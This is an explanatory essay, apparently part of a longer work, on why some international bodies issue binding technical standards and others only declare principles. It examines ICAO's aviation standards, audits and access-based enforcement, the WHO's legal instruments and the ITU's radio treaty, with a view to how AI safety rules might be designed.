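# Why some international bodies issue binding technical standards and others only declare principles, and what this means for AI safety rules

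## What it means for an international standard to bind

International standards are rules that governments or industries in several countries follow in common, on matters from runway markings to food additives. Some have the force of law between states and some have none. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flight, sets minimum standards for licensing pilots under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created it. Article 33 of the convention obliges every member state to accept a pilot's licence from the country that registered the aircraft, so long as that country's requirements are at least as high as the minimum (FCDO, 1953). By contrast, states do not have to apply the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO reports that its 193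 member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021 by acclamation, which means without a counted vote. Its opening resolution asks them to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis" (UNESCO, 2022).

A state that turns away a properly licensed foreign pilot is normally in breach of a treaty, but it can take no action on the recommendation on AI without breaching any obligation. Governments and AI companies are now proposing safety rules for the most capable AI models, and it matters a good deal whether those rules end up closer to the binding rules on pilots' licences or to the recommendation.

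A technical standard is a requirement specific enough that an inspector can tell whether someone has met it. A declaration of principles is a text in which states endorse general aims without accepting a legal duty or a testable requirement. Many technical standards also carry no legal duty, so legal force alone does not distinguish the two.

### Duty, precision and outside authority

In ordinary speech, "binding" conflates three properties of a rule. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates them into obligation (the rule is law), precision (it is definite) and delegation (somebody other than the state concerned can apply it).

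Obligation means that a state has a legal duty, so other states may judge its conduct under international law. An injured state can bring a legal claim, ask for reparation and, within limits, retaliate. Precision is how clearly a rule states what a state must do in given circumstances. Delegation is the authority that states give a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an international agency, to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it and sometimes add to it. It ranges from a secretariat that only collects reports, near the weak end, to enforcement by a third party, at the strong end. All three are matters of degree, and each can be high while the others are low.

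The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a legally binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations, and no independent institution backed them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but the governments that signed it specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations, to signal that international law did not govern it. Strong delegation without legal obligation is much rarer. States do leave discretion to bodies such as the World Bank, but they almost never set up a court to apply rules that are not law.

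Precision matters more in international law than in domestic law. A national legislature can forbid reckless driving and leave the courts to decide what counts as reckless. Few international rules have such a court behind them, so states usually interpret vague rules for themselves. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a North American labour agreement that required its parties to "provide for high labor standards", a duty so vague that no one could easily show a breach. They also warn that a precise rule is not necessarily a strict one. If drivers normally do 50 miles an hour, a sign reading "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 will change nothing.

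The three properties don't measure whether anyone obeys. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether legal form improves it. A rule is legally binding if it creates a duty under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. It is binding in practice if the consequences of ignoring it are serious enough that states or firms comply, whether or not the law requires them to. A rule can be binding in either sense without the other. Governments sign some treaties that everyone expects them to drop when circumstances change, and engineers all over the world follow technical standards that no treaty imposes.

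### Four legal forms

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, contains three of the four forms that matter most within a few lines of each other, so they are easy to compare there.

The most familiar form is the treaty that each state ratifies. The word "convention" now generally refers to a formal treaty among many states, according to *Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025), a set of factsheets from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency. Signing a treaty is often only a first step. *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), explains that a state that signs subject to ratification has not yet consented to the treaty's duties, though in the meantime it must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It takes on those duties when it deposits a formal instrument, usually after its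 own parliament or cabinet has approved. Under Article 19 of the *Constitution of the World Health Organization*, the WHO's assembly of members can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention comes into force for each member only when that member accepts it. A member that declines need only do so within eighteen months and give the WHO its reasons.

Articles 21 and 22 provide for regulations, which members must opt out of rather than into. Once the assembly has adopted a regulation and given notice of it, the regulation comes into force for every member except those that reject it or enter a reservation (a stated exception) before the deadline. Regulations can cover only a few technical subjects: quarantine and other measures against the spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic procedures, and the safety, purity, labelling and advertising of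 medicines in international trade. For any other subject within the WHO's remit, the assembly has to choose between a convention and a recommendation.

Under Article 23, a recommendation can deal with anything the organisation works on, but it creates no legal duty to follow it. A recommendation can still be exact, such as a numerical limit on a contaminant, and an inspector could quickly check compliance with it.

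Declarations also lack legal force, and they are usually more general. UNESCO's declarations set out principles and norms "intended to inspire the action of Member States". Abbott and colleagues point out that non-binding texts can still change what governments expect of each other over the years, and so contribute to customary law, the part of international law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. How far a given declaration has had that effect is often sharply disputed.

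### Why silence can count as consent

Opt-out rules rest on tacit acceptance, which treats a state's silence by a deadline as consent to a rule or an amendment. The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, shows why this is useful. Its 1960 version let amendments take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to come into force. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that included all of these amendments and changed the procedure. An amendment to most of the technical annexes now takes effect after a set period, normally two years, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments generally come into force within 18 to 24 months,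 according to the IMO.

Amendments to the WHO's constitution need individual acceptance by two-thirds of its members, while amendments to its International Health Regulations, which cover the spread of disease, take effect for members that do not object in time. In 1998 the WHO's assembly voted to amend the constitution to enlarge the executive board from 32 seats to 34. The change came into force in September 2005, according to the treaty record in United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*. A 1965 amendment to Article 7 is still marked in a footnote to the WHO text as not in force. For one set of amendments to the Regulations, members had eighteen months to object, until 1 December 2023, under the timetable in a WHO circular that the Government of Canada (2024) published. The amendments would take effect on 31 May 2024, two years after the notice, and a late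 objection would have no effect.

Controversy explains little of the difference, since hardly any government can have cared strongly about two extra seats on a board. Ratification takes up ministers' and legislators' time, and a small technical change is rarely their most urgent business, so it waits under any procedure that requires them to act. *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, a 2013 guest post on the law blog Opinio Juris, argues that states often do nothing by default, so much depends on how the rules treat inaction. There is some evidence that the wording of the choice matters too. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith 2013) studied clauses that let states vary their commitments under a treaty and found that the framing of those clauses had a powerful effect on what states did, which would not be expected of purely calculating governments. Those clauses are not technical regulations,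 so the finding supports the case for opt-out rules without proving it.

Tacit acceptance also suits technical rules because states are more willing to let silence bind them when each change is small, specialists have drafted it, and they can still reject it. A WHO member's rejection exempts only that member, whereas under the ship safety treaty enough objections stop an amendment for everyone. A government may stay silent because it agrees, or only because nobody in the ministry read the notice. In the second case, it takes on a legal duty without a plan, or perhaps even a laboratory, for carrying it out.

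### Coordination, cooperation and access

Whether a standard binds in practice depends on more than its legal form, because some rules are much easier to keep than others. In a coordination problem, each party gains from following the same rule as the others and has little reason to cheat. For example, suppose two neighbouring states must each choose the unit in which air traffic controllers give altitude. State A's pilots are used to feet and state B's to metres. Each state gets 3 if both choose its own unit, 2 if both choose the other's, and 0 if they choose different units. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

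| | B uses feet | B uses metres |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses feet** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses metres** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two states may argue for years about which unit to adopt. But once they have settled on feet, going back to metres would cut B's payoff from 2 to 0. The states need somebody to name one rule and make sure that everyone knows it. Abbott and colleagues observe that states sometimes leave such standards non-binding, because parties have reason to follow them if they expect others to.

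In a cooperation problem, everyone gains if all comply, but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. Suppose the two states share polluted air. A state that cuts its pollution gives up 3, and each state, including the one that made the cut, gains 2.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. A gets 1 more by polluting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both pollute and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut. Drafting the rule more clearly will not help, because it was already clear.

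A's best choice changes if B can withhold something A values. Suppose B closes its ports to A's ships whenever A fails to cut, and using those ports is worth 2 to A. Polluting now brings A 0 instead of 2 when B cuts, and −2 instead of 0 when B does not. Cutting still brings 1 and −1, so A does better by cutting whatever B does. Withholding anything worth more than 1 to A would have the same effect. Under an access condition, others withhold something valuable in this way, such as airspace, a radio frequency or an export market, from those who fail a standard.

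Ship safety standards bind partly through port inspections. The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, but a port inspector with clear grounds to think that a ship's condition does not match its safety certificate must keep it from sailing until it can do so safely. Similarly, a pilot whose licence falls short of the international standard may not fly into another country without that country's permission.

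Access conditions have limits. Whoever withholds access usually loses something too, since a closed port earns no fees, and a threat may not be believable if carrying it out would mean a large loss. The standard also has to be precise enough for an official to tell a pass from a fail. And there must be a benefit that can be withheld. No state can stop a neighbour from breathing cleaner air, even if the neighbour did nothing to clean it.

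Most real rules involve some of both problems. Shipping nations all gain from a common form of safety certificate, but each shipowner still saves money by skimping on the repairs it certifies. The second table also makes cooperation look harder than it is, because it assumes that the two states meet only once and care only about their own scores. In reality, states deal with each other repeatedly, and a reputation for cheating hurts them. Van Aaken (2018) argues that laboratory experiments with such games could help in designing treaties that sustain deeper cooperation on problems such as climate change.

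### Whether declarations grow into standards

Largely the same governments belong to ICAO, the WHO, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (which manages the radio spectrum) and the Codex Alimentarius Commission (which sets food standards). Yet they accept rules from some of these bodies that they would not accept from others. The difference may come from the rule's legal form, the precision of its subject matter, the kind of problem it addresses, or whether other states have something they can withhold.

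People who work on new fields of regulation often give another explanation, that principles come first and standards follow with time. Some cases fit this pattern. The vague ozone convention of 1985 led within two years to the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed, legally binding rules, and later to a procedure for dealing with states that fell behind. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights preceded the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that turned many of the declaration's aspirations into duties.

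Other cases do not fit this pattern. *Can Legalization Last?*, a study of the international whaling regime, found that its rules kept high obligation, high precision and low delegation through large changes in membership and strictness, despite lawsuits and legislative pressure in the United States for stronger outside authority. Monetary rules softened when governments moved from fixed to floating exchange rates. There is also a selection problem, since people remember the declarations that led to treaties and forget the many that led nowhere. Some governments choose a declaration because they do not want a treaty, and the forest principles of 1992 even have the words "Non-Legally Binding" in their title. Abbott and colleagues, who knew of all these examples except the details of the whaling study, declined to take a position on whether international rules tend to harden over time. The progression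 from declaration to standard is therefore a hypothesis that has to be checked against the history of each body.

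## Aviation: ICAO's standards and how they are enforced

International technical rules for aircraft were more legally binding in 1919 than they are today. The Paris Convention, signed that year, was the first general treaty on civil flight. It had eight technical annexes on subjects such as aircraft markings, airworthiness certificates, lights and signals, and crew qualifications. Article 39 gave the annexes the same effect as the treaty. The treaty also set up an International Commission for Air Navigation, which could amend an annex by three-quarters of all possible votes. An amendment applied to every party, and a government could avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

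The United States signed the convention but did not ratify it, and Germany and the Soviet Union never joined. The commission could amend the existing annexes by vote, but adding a new one required ratification. In June 1935 governments signed a protocol in Brussels for an annex on radio communications but never ratified it, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, a history on its website.

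In 1944 governments met in Chicago to replace the existing aviation treaty, and they drafted twelve technical annexes alongside the new one. Until enough of them had ratified the treaty, a provisional organisation did the work under the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, which allowed it to exist for at most three years. From 1945 its specialists revised the draft annexes and its council approved them as recommendations, which members could choose whether to write into national law. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, took effect on 4 April 1947. The permanent ICAO Council could then adopt the same kind of text as a standard, and each state had to follow it or tell ICAO how its own practice differed.

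The drafts were technical from the start, and governments had agreed in 1944, before the provisional body wrote anything, that the permanent one would give such texts legal status. This history gives little support to the idea that principles come first and standards follow. Compared with 1919, governments also gained a right to depart from the standards.

### How a standard takes effect

ICAO defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation, and to which states "will conform". A recommended practice is one whose uniform application is desirable, and to which states "will endeavour to conform". ICAO calls the two together Standards and Recommended Practices. In 2014 there were about 12,000 of them in 19 annexes, from personnel licensing (Annex 1) to safety management (Annex 19).

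A proposal can come from a member state, a body within ICAO or another international organisation. It goes first to the Air Navigation Commission, 19 specialists whom the Council appoints for their personal expertise. The commission usually hands difficult questions to a panel of 15 to 20 experts, who write the first full draft. ICAO then sends the draft to all its members, which normally have three months to comment, and the commission revises it. These steps take about two years.

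Article 54(l) of the convention requires the Council to adopt standards and recommended practices and to designate them, "for convenience", as annexes. Under Article 90, adoption needs a two-thirds vote of the Council (24 of its 36 members) at a meeting called for the purpose. The Council then submits the text to every member state. It takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of ICAO's members (97 of 193) register their disapproval in the meantime. Albisinni's *The Rise of Global Standards*, a study of ICAO's rule-making, notes that members have never used this veto.

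Twenty-four governments, two-thirds of the Council's 36 members, can make a rule for all 193 ICAO members. The Assembly, in which every member has a vote, elects the Council. It must choose 11 members from the states of chief importance in air transport, 12 from those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and 13 so that every major region has a seat. Expert panels also have few places, and Albisinni doubts that developing countries can take an effective part in all of them. ICAO partly makes up for this by consulting every member on the draft.

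Changing the convention itself is far slower. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members, and it binds only those that ratify. In 2019 the Assembly still noted "with concern" how slowly members were ratifying amendments.

Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When the Council amends an existing standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days from adoption to give notice. The Council must inform all other members of any difference it is notified of. A state can notify a difference years after a standard is adopted, if its practice changes or it can no longer comply, whereas a WHO member has to reject a health regulation before a deadline. Article 38 does not cover recommended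 practices, but the Assembly urges states to report differences from those too.

ICAO can adopt a standard faster than manufacturers and regulators can implement it. In a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly, the United States complained that some standards had implementation dates that were unachievable worldwide from the outset. Its examples included automatic tracking of aircraft in distress and cockpit recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. Manufacturers had to design the equipment, and regulators had to write and enforce national rules for it, before any airline could comply.

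States have no right to differ from ICAO's rules of flight over the high seas. Article 12 requires each state to make sure that aircraft follow the local rules of flight wherever they are, and to keep its own rules as close as possible to ICAO's. Over the high seas, the rules established under the convention apply, and the Council has designated Annex 2, the Rules of the Air, as those rules. Choosing rules for the high seas is almost purely a coordination problem, because two aircraft from different countries on crossing tracks need the same rule about who gives way, and neither gains by following a different one.

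### Whether the standards are law

Lawyers have argued for decades about the legal status of the standards everywhere else. Abeyratne (2023), in *Current Legal Problems in Interpreting International Civil Aviation Law*, holds that the convention lets the Council adopt annexes but removes any legal obligation on members to follow the standards in them. Several passages of the treaty support this view. The Council calls its standards annexes only "for convenience", whereas the Paris Convention gave its annexes the force of the treaty. In Article 37 each state undertakes to "collaborate in securing the highest practicable degree of uniformity", which is a duty to work towards uniformity. Article 38 applies whenever a state "deems it necessary" to differ, which seems to leave that judgment to the state. Thomas Buergenthal similarly argued in a 1969 book on ICAO's law-making that states have to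 comply only if they find it practicable.

Albisinni reads the same articles differently. States are not free to depart from a standard as they choose, because they may do so only if compliance is impracticable or a different rule is necessary, and they must report the departure. Other articles also build the standards into treaty duties. The duty in Article 33 to recognise foreign licences, for instance, depends on minimum standards "which may be established from time to time". The governments of 1944 therefore accepted the legal consequences of standards that nobody had yet written. Albisinni adds that letting each state do as it pleased would defeat the convention's purpose, which is uniformity. Even so, he describes the standards as not formally binding in themselves and finds their force in the treaty articles around them.

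The two readings give different answers only when a state departs from a standard for a bad reason. The conditions in Article 38 add very little unless somebody else can review the state's judgement. Article 84 allows the ICAO Council to decide disputes between members, but according to Abeyratne, South Korea told the 2022 Assembly that the Council had never decided one. In May 2025 the Council made its first ruling on the merits of a dispute, finding against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. That case concerned the use of weapons against civil aircraft and did not change the status of technical standards.

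On either reading, a state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, because Article 38 provides that it "shall give immediate notification". States therefore have a firm legal duty to comply or report, and a state that ignores a standard without giving notice breaches the treaty.

### What a notified difference costs

Reporting a difference keeps a state within the law, but its airlines can still face consequences because a few articles let other states control access. Under Article 6, a scheduled international service needs a state's permission to fly over or into it, which gives every government something valuable to withhold. Abeyratne regards this as the provision that has done most to restrict competition between airlines.

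Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. An airline from a small country can therefore fly its own aircraft with its own pilots to a hundred other countries without a separate inspection by each. Albisinni contrasts this conditional mutual recognition with the European Union's internal market, where a product lawful in one member state is presumed acceptable in the rest.

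If a state requires less pilot training than Annex 1 does and notifies ICAO of the difference, Article 39 requires it to write the shortfall on each licence. Under Article 40, the licence holder may then fly internationally only with the permission of each country entered. The same rules apply to aircraft that fall short of the airworthiness standards.

These articles do not cover every annex. Airports and air traffic control stay in their own country, so foreign officials cannot turn them away at the border as they can a substandard aircraft. Article 28 requires states to provide such facilities only so far as they find practicable. A foreign government can bar its own airlines from an unsafe airport, but its country then loses the route.

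### From an accident to a rule

Many standards are written in response to accidents, and Annex 13 sets out how states must investigate them. The state where an accident happened must open an investigation, protect the evidence and share its findings with the other states involved, such as the one that registered the aircraft. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. Blame and liability are handled in separate proceedings, partly because people who fear prosecution are less likely to tell investigators what went wrong.

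On 12 November 1996 a Saudi Boeing 747 climbing out of Delhi collided near the town of Charkhi Dadri with a Kazakh Ilyushin Il-76 coming in to land, killing all 349 people on the two aircraft. The controller had cleared the Kazakh crew to descend to 15,000 feet and the Saudi crew to climb to 14,000. The Indian inquiry found that the Kazakh aircraft had gone below its assigned height, and named its crew's weak English as a contributing factor.

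ICAO had long recommended that English be available for radio contact with foreign crews, but it had no test of how well anyone spoke it. In 1998 the Assembly asked the Council to make language proficiency a priority. A study group of language and aviation specialists then developed a six-level scale, which the Council adopted in March 2003. By 5 March 2008, pilots on international flights and the controllers who speak to them had to reach Level 4 in the language they use on the radio. Ground stations serving international routes had to offer English on request.

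An examiner marks pilots on six language skills: pronunciation, structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction. The lowest mark is the overall result, so a pilot with Level 3 in comprehension and Level 5 in everything else fails. These rules turned a vague expectation that crews should understand each other into a requirement an inspector could check.

Many states were not ready. In September 2007 the Assembly asked those that would miss the deadline to publish their plans for catching up and the precautions they would take meanwhile. It urged other states to waive the permission requirement of Article 40, for up to three years, for pilots from countries that had published them. The Assembly kept the standard but sought to suspend the penalty for states that were open about falling short. The deadline came more than eleven years after the collision, and the waiver could add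 up to three more.

Each state also chooses its own language test, so the same level can mean different things in different countries. The problem extends beyond language tests. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that most states had no effective system for supervising the examiners who conduct flight and practical tests.

The same audits found accident investigation to be the weakest area. Only 44 per cent of states had an independent investigation authority, and 38 per cent had a working process for investigating serious incidents, which are near misses. If a country investigates badly, the people who write the standards may never learn about the faults it fails to find.

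### Unreported differences and the audits

The system of notified differences depends on states to report their own shortcomings, but for decades many neither applied the standards nor told ICAO. Other governments therefore could not reliably tell which states followed which standards. In 2013 the ICAO Council still called the situation "far from satisfactory" in *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper for that year's Assembly. Most of the states that failed to report had no procedure for identifying their differences. Some struggled to interpret the standards after translation or to keep up with the number of amendments. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences, in some instances doing so an average of 22 months after the amendment became applicable.

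An exact count of unreported differences from ICAO's standards would require comparing every national rulebook, and what inspectors do in practice, with thousands of provisions. ICAO's auditors check whether each state has a system for reporting differences. By the end of 2024, a little over 60 per cent of the audited states had an effective one. Annex 15 separately requires each state to publish its significant differences in the manual that foreign pilots and airlines consult, and ICAO found that 80 per cent of states had difficulty doing this.

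ICAO set up the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1998 because self-reporting had failed. The Assembly made the audits mandatory for all members, although each state also signs a memorandum consenting to them. An audit examines the government's ability to supervise aviation, not the airlines. The auditors mark each of a set of standard questions, 790 in the edition used up to 2024, as satisfactory or not. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. To clear a failed question, the state has to correct the fault and ICAO has to verify the evidence.

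The worldwide average score was 69.8 per cent in 2025, up from 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024 and 62.47 per cent ten years earlier, according to the aviation news site Aviación al Día. By 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states, and 86 of them scored at least 75 per cent, according to a poster from ICAO (2025). Grouping the questions by the eight elements that ICAO expects in a national oversight system shows a pattern that is not visible in the averages.

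| Element of oversight | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
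| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The first five rows describe the system a state sets up, and the last three describe how the state uses it. The first group rose by 9.6 points on average and the second by 3.7. States have found it easier to pass laws and hire staff than to keep inspecting airlines and make them fix what the inspectors find. About 40 per cent of states have no procedure for graduated penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline does not correct a fault in time. We would expect this from a cooperation problem, since strict inspection costs the government money and annoys its airlines, while much of the benefit goes to foreign passengers and people on the ground in other countries.

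Scores also differ by subject, and they are mostly higher where other countries can refuse a certificate. In 2024 the average was 82.5 per cent for aircraft airworthiness, 74.5 for personnel licensing, 71.9 for aircraft operations, 66.4 for both air navigation services and airports, and 56.1 for accident investigation. ICAO suggests that the last three subjects score lower because they joined the audits only in 2005, six years after the others. Both factors probably contribute, though a six-year delay seems a weak explanation for so large a gap nearly two decades later.

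An audit can prompt fast improvement. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, after the authorities addressed the faults that ICAO had listed, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports. Among states that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, 50 raised their score, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 fell, by 15.3. ICAO takes this as a sign that the audits work, but the evidence is modest because 44 per cent of these scores fell.

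The programme is also small. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audit activities and states postponed seven more, according to the programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026). The auditors recorded 2,862 faults that year and closed 985. Some scores are so old that the official in charge sees a need to consider time limits on them. Six states, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, had never been audited by the end of 2024.

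If ICAO's auditors find that a state's supervision is too weak to ensure that its operators follow the standards, they can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that ICAO publishes the warning and gives all its members the details so that they can take whatever action they think necessary. Governments with large markets impose the penalties, while ICAO itself does not ground aircraft or close airspace. Proposals to copy ICAO for AI have to take this into account.

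### The American ratings and the European list

The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation regulators since 1992. Its inspectors check whether a country's regulator enforces ICAO's standards on licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and rate the country Category 1 if it does and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already serve the United States may continue under closer inspection, but they cannot add flights or routes. US airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

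The rating applies to a whole country, however good its individual airlines are. When the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines lost the right to expand in the United States, their largest foreign market, while American competitors could still add flights to Mexico. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023. India was in Category 2 from January 2014 to April 2015. A demotion gives well-run airlines a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

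The European Union bans airlines outright. Its Air Safety List dates from 2006 and rests on a 2005 regulation. The European Commission updates the list on the advice of safety experts from the member states, who judge airlines and their regulators mainly against ICAO's standards. A listed airline may not fly to, from or over the EU. In the June 2026 update, the Commission banned 154 airlines. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose regulators it considered inadequate, and 22 came from Russia, according to FlyMag. The Commission banned the other six for faults of their own and restricted two more.

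The list also works by influencing passengers. The Commission includes some airlines that do not fly to Europe so that travellers can avoid them elsewhere (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*). Half of Europeans know of the list, and only 8 per cent say they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, according to a Commission announcement (Kurzy.cz, 2026, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*), though people may behave differently from their survey answers when they find a cheap ticket. A banned airline can still reach Europe by hiring an aircraft and crew from an approved one, and it may paint the aircraft in its own colours (European Commission, *EU Air Safety List*).

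Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's list of banned airlines from its first edition until June 2026. To get the ban lifted, the country's regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines and left seven in operation, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The government eventually made a sacrifice to regain access, but it took twenty years. A ban is a weaker threat to a country whose airlines have little prospect of flying to Europe.

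The European Commission added Russian airlines to the EU Air Safety List in April 2022, after Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. The listing did not reduce their access to the EU, which had already closed its airspace to them in February in response to the invasion of Ukraine.

### Whether enforcement prevents accidents

The evidence that audits and bans reduce accidents is weaker than the evidence that they change what governments do. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents each year up to 2024 with a projection that applies the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the growing traffic of later years. Actual accidents fell well below the projection after the audits began in 1999. But the comparison includes no group of countries that went without audits. It also assumes that the accident rate would never have improved on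 its best year before 1999, although aircraft and warning systems were getting better anyway. ICAO credits technology and other safety measures along with the audits.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a separate audit that inspects airlines, not governments. In 2025 airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, according to InTravel Report's *IATA 2025 Aviation Safety Report* (2026). But airlines choose whether to apply, and those that pass are likely to be richer, with newer fleets and stricter regulators at home. They would probably have had fewer accidents than other airlines even without the audit.

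Crashes are now so rare that the effect is hard to measure. Scheduled airlines had four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million, according to ICAO figures reported in The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* (2026). At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident in about 90 years. Even if better regulation halved its crash risk, nobody could tell from its crash record within a working lifetime. A convincing study would have to pool many countries over many years, or count something more common than crashes, such as the faults that inspectors find when foreign aircraft land.

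Another problem with bans is that a banned airline usually keeps flying elsewhere. The EU's list protects people in Europe by keeping the airline out of European skies, but passengers on its other routes are safer only if the ban pushes its regulator to improve. The Kyrgyz case suggests that this can take a very long time.

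## Radio and telecommunications: the ITU's binding and voluntary rules

ICAO's standards draw their force from several treaty articles, so it is hard to tell how much their legal form alone matters. The effect of legal form is easier to see at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which Singapore has cited as a model for AI. The ITU, with its 193 member states, produces both a binding treaty on radio and thousands of voluntary recommendations on telephone and data networks. Engineers follow many of the recommendations closely, while governments have ignored some of the treaty's plainest rules for years, so legal force alone does not explain compliance.

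### The radio treaty

In the first years of radio, the Marconi company told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that carried a rival's equipment. Thirty states signed the first International Radiotelegraph Convention in Berlin on 3 November 1906. It required ships and coast stations to accept each other's messages whatever equipment they used, and it made SOS the distress signal. Radio law began with specific duties that anyone could check, as aviation law did in 1919.

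Its successor, the Radio Regulations, is a four-volume treaty of more than 2,000 pages. It covers over 40 kinds of radio service, from broadcasting to space research, on frequencies from 8.3 kilohertz to 3,000 gigahertz, according to ITU (2024). Governments allocate each frequency band to one or more services by treaty, and national regulators then assign specific frequencies within the band to individual users.

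The rules can be very precise. In the band from 1,518 to 1,525 megahertz, a mobile satellite system faces a much stricter limit on its signal strength over the United States between longitudes 71° and 125° west than it does in neighbouring bands. In July 2026 the Radio Regulations Board, twelve specialists whom the members elect to interpret the treaty, decided how operators can show that they comply. An operator's government can either promise that no satellite will transmit in the band while visible from any point in that territory, or describe, for the ITU to publish, a method for staying under the limit.

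A World Radiocommunication Conference revises the treaty about every four years. More than 3,900 delegates from 163 states attended the 2023 conference in Dubai, according to Watson's *WRC-23 dossier updated with outcomes*. They negotiated for four weeks, and their changes took effect on 1 January 2025. Conferences decide by consensus. When a state cannot accept the common allocation, a footnote to the table often records a different one for its territory.

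Agreeing on a frequency plan is mostly a coordination problem, but governments still fight over which plan to adopt because their industries have much at stake. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, written for an American think tank, Kane and Scherer (2026) treat the next conference, in Shanghai in 2027, as a contest with China, the host. They want the United States to defend the use of the whole 6-gigahertz band for Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices, while many mobile operators want part of the band for their own networks.

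### How far the treaty binds

Article 4 of the ITU's constitution makes the Radio Regulations binding on all members. Article 6 limits the duty to comply to stations that provide international services or could cause harmful interference to another country's radio, so states have more freedom over equipment that affects nobody abroad. It also requires governments to impose the rules on the companies they authorise, because companies are not parties to the treaty.

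A government can enter reservations when it signs a revision. After signing, it must apply the revision provisionally even before it formally consents. If the government says nothing for 36 months after the revision takes effect, the constitution treats it as having consented. This is tacit acceptance, with more time to reconsider than the WHO gives its members. Hinricher points out in *The Law-Making of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)* that states have a legal right to stay outside a revision, but the resulting technical problems would discourage them from using it.

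Article 48 leaves members "entire freedom" over military radio, although military stations must avoid harmful interference as far as possible. A government can abuse this exemption by calling almost any transmitter military to avoid the rules. In 2022 members therefore adopted Resolution 216, which allows the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, the office that administers the treaty, to ask a government to justify its claim. If the government disputes the Bureau's assessment, the case goes to the Board, and the government can then appeal to the next world conference. An appeal suspends the Board's decision until the conference rules, which can take almost four years.

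Lawyers disagree about a government's obligations while its appeal is pending. Franzoso (2023), in *ITU Resolution 216 (2022) Art. 9 and the "Third Way"*, argues that a state that loses its appeal is also responsible for its conduct during the wait, because members have consistently treated the Board's decisions as binding. But Franzoso concedes that nothing in the ITU's treaties makes the conference's ruling retroactive, so a government with good lawyers could reasonably expect to gain time by appealing.

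### A satellite's place in the queue

The Radio Regulations give satellite operators a valuable protection that they can lose. A geostationary satellite orbits above the equator at the speed the Earth turns, so it stays over one spot. Two such satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies can drown out each other's signals. An entry in the ITU's Master International Frequency Register gives a satellite's frequencies international protection against interference from newcomers.

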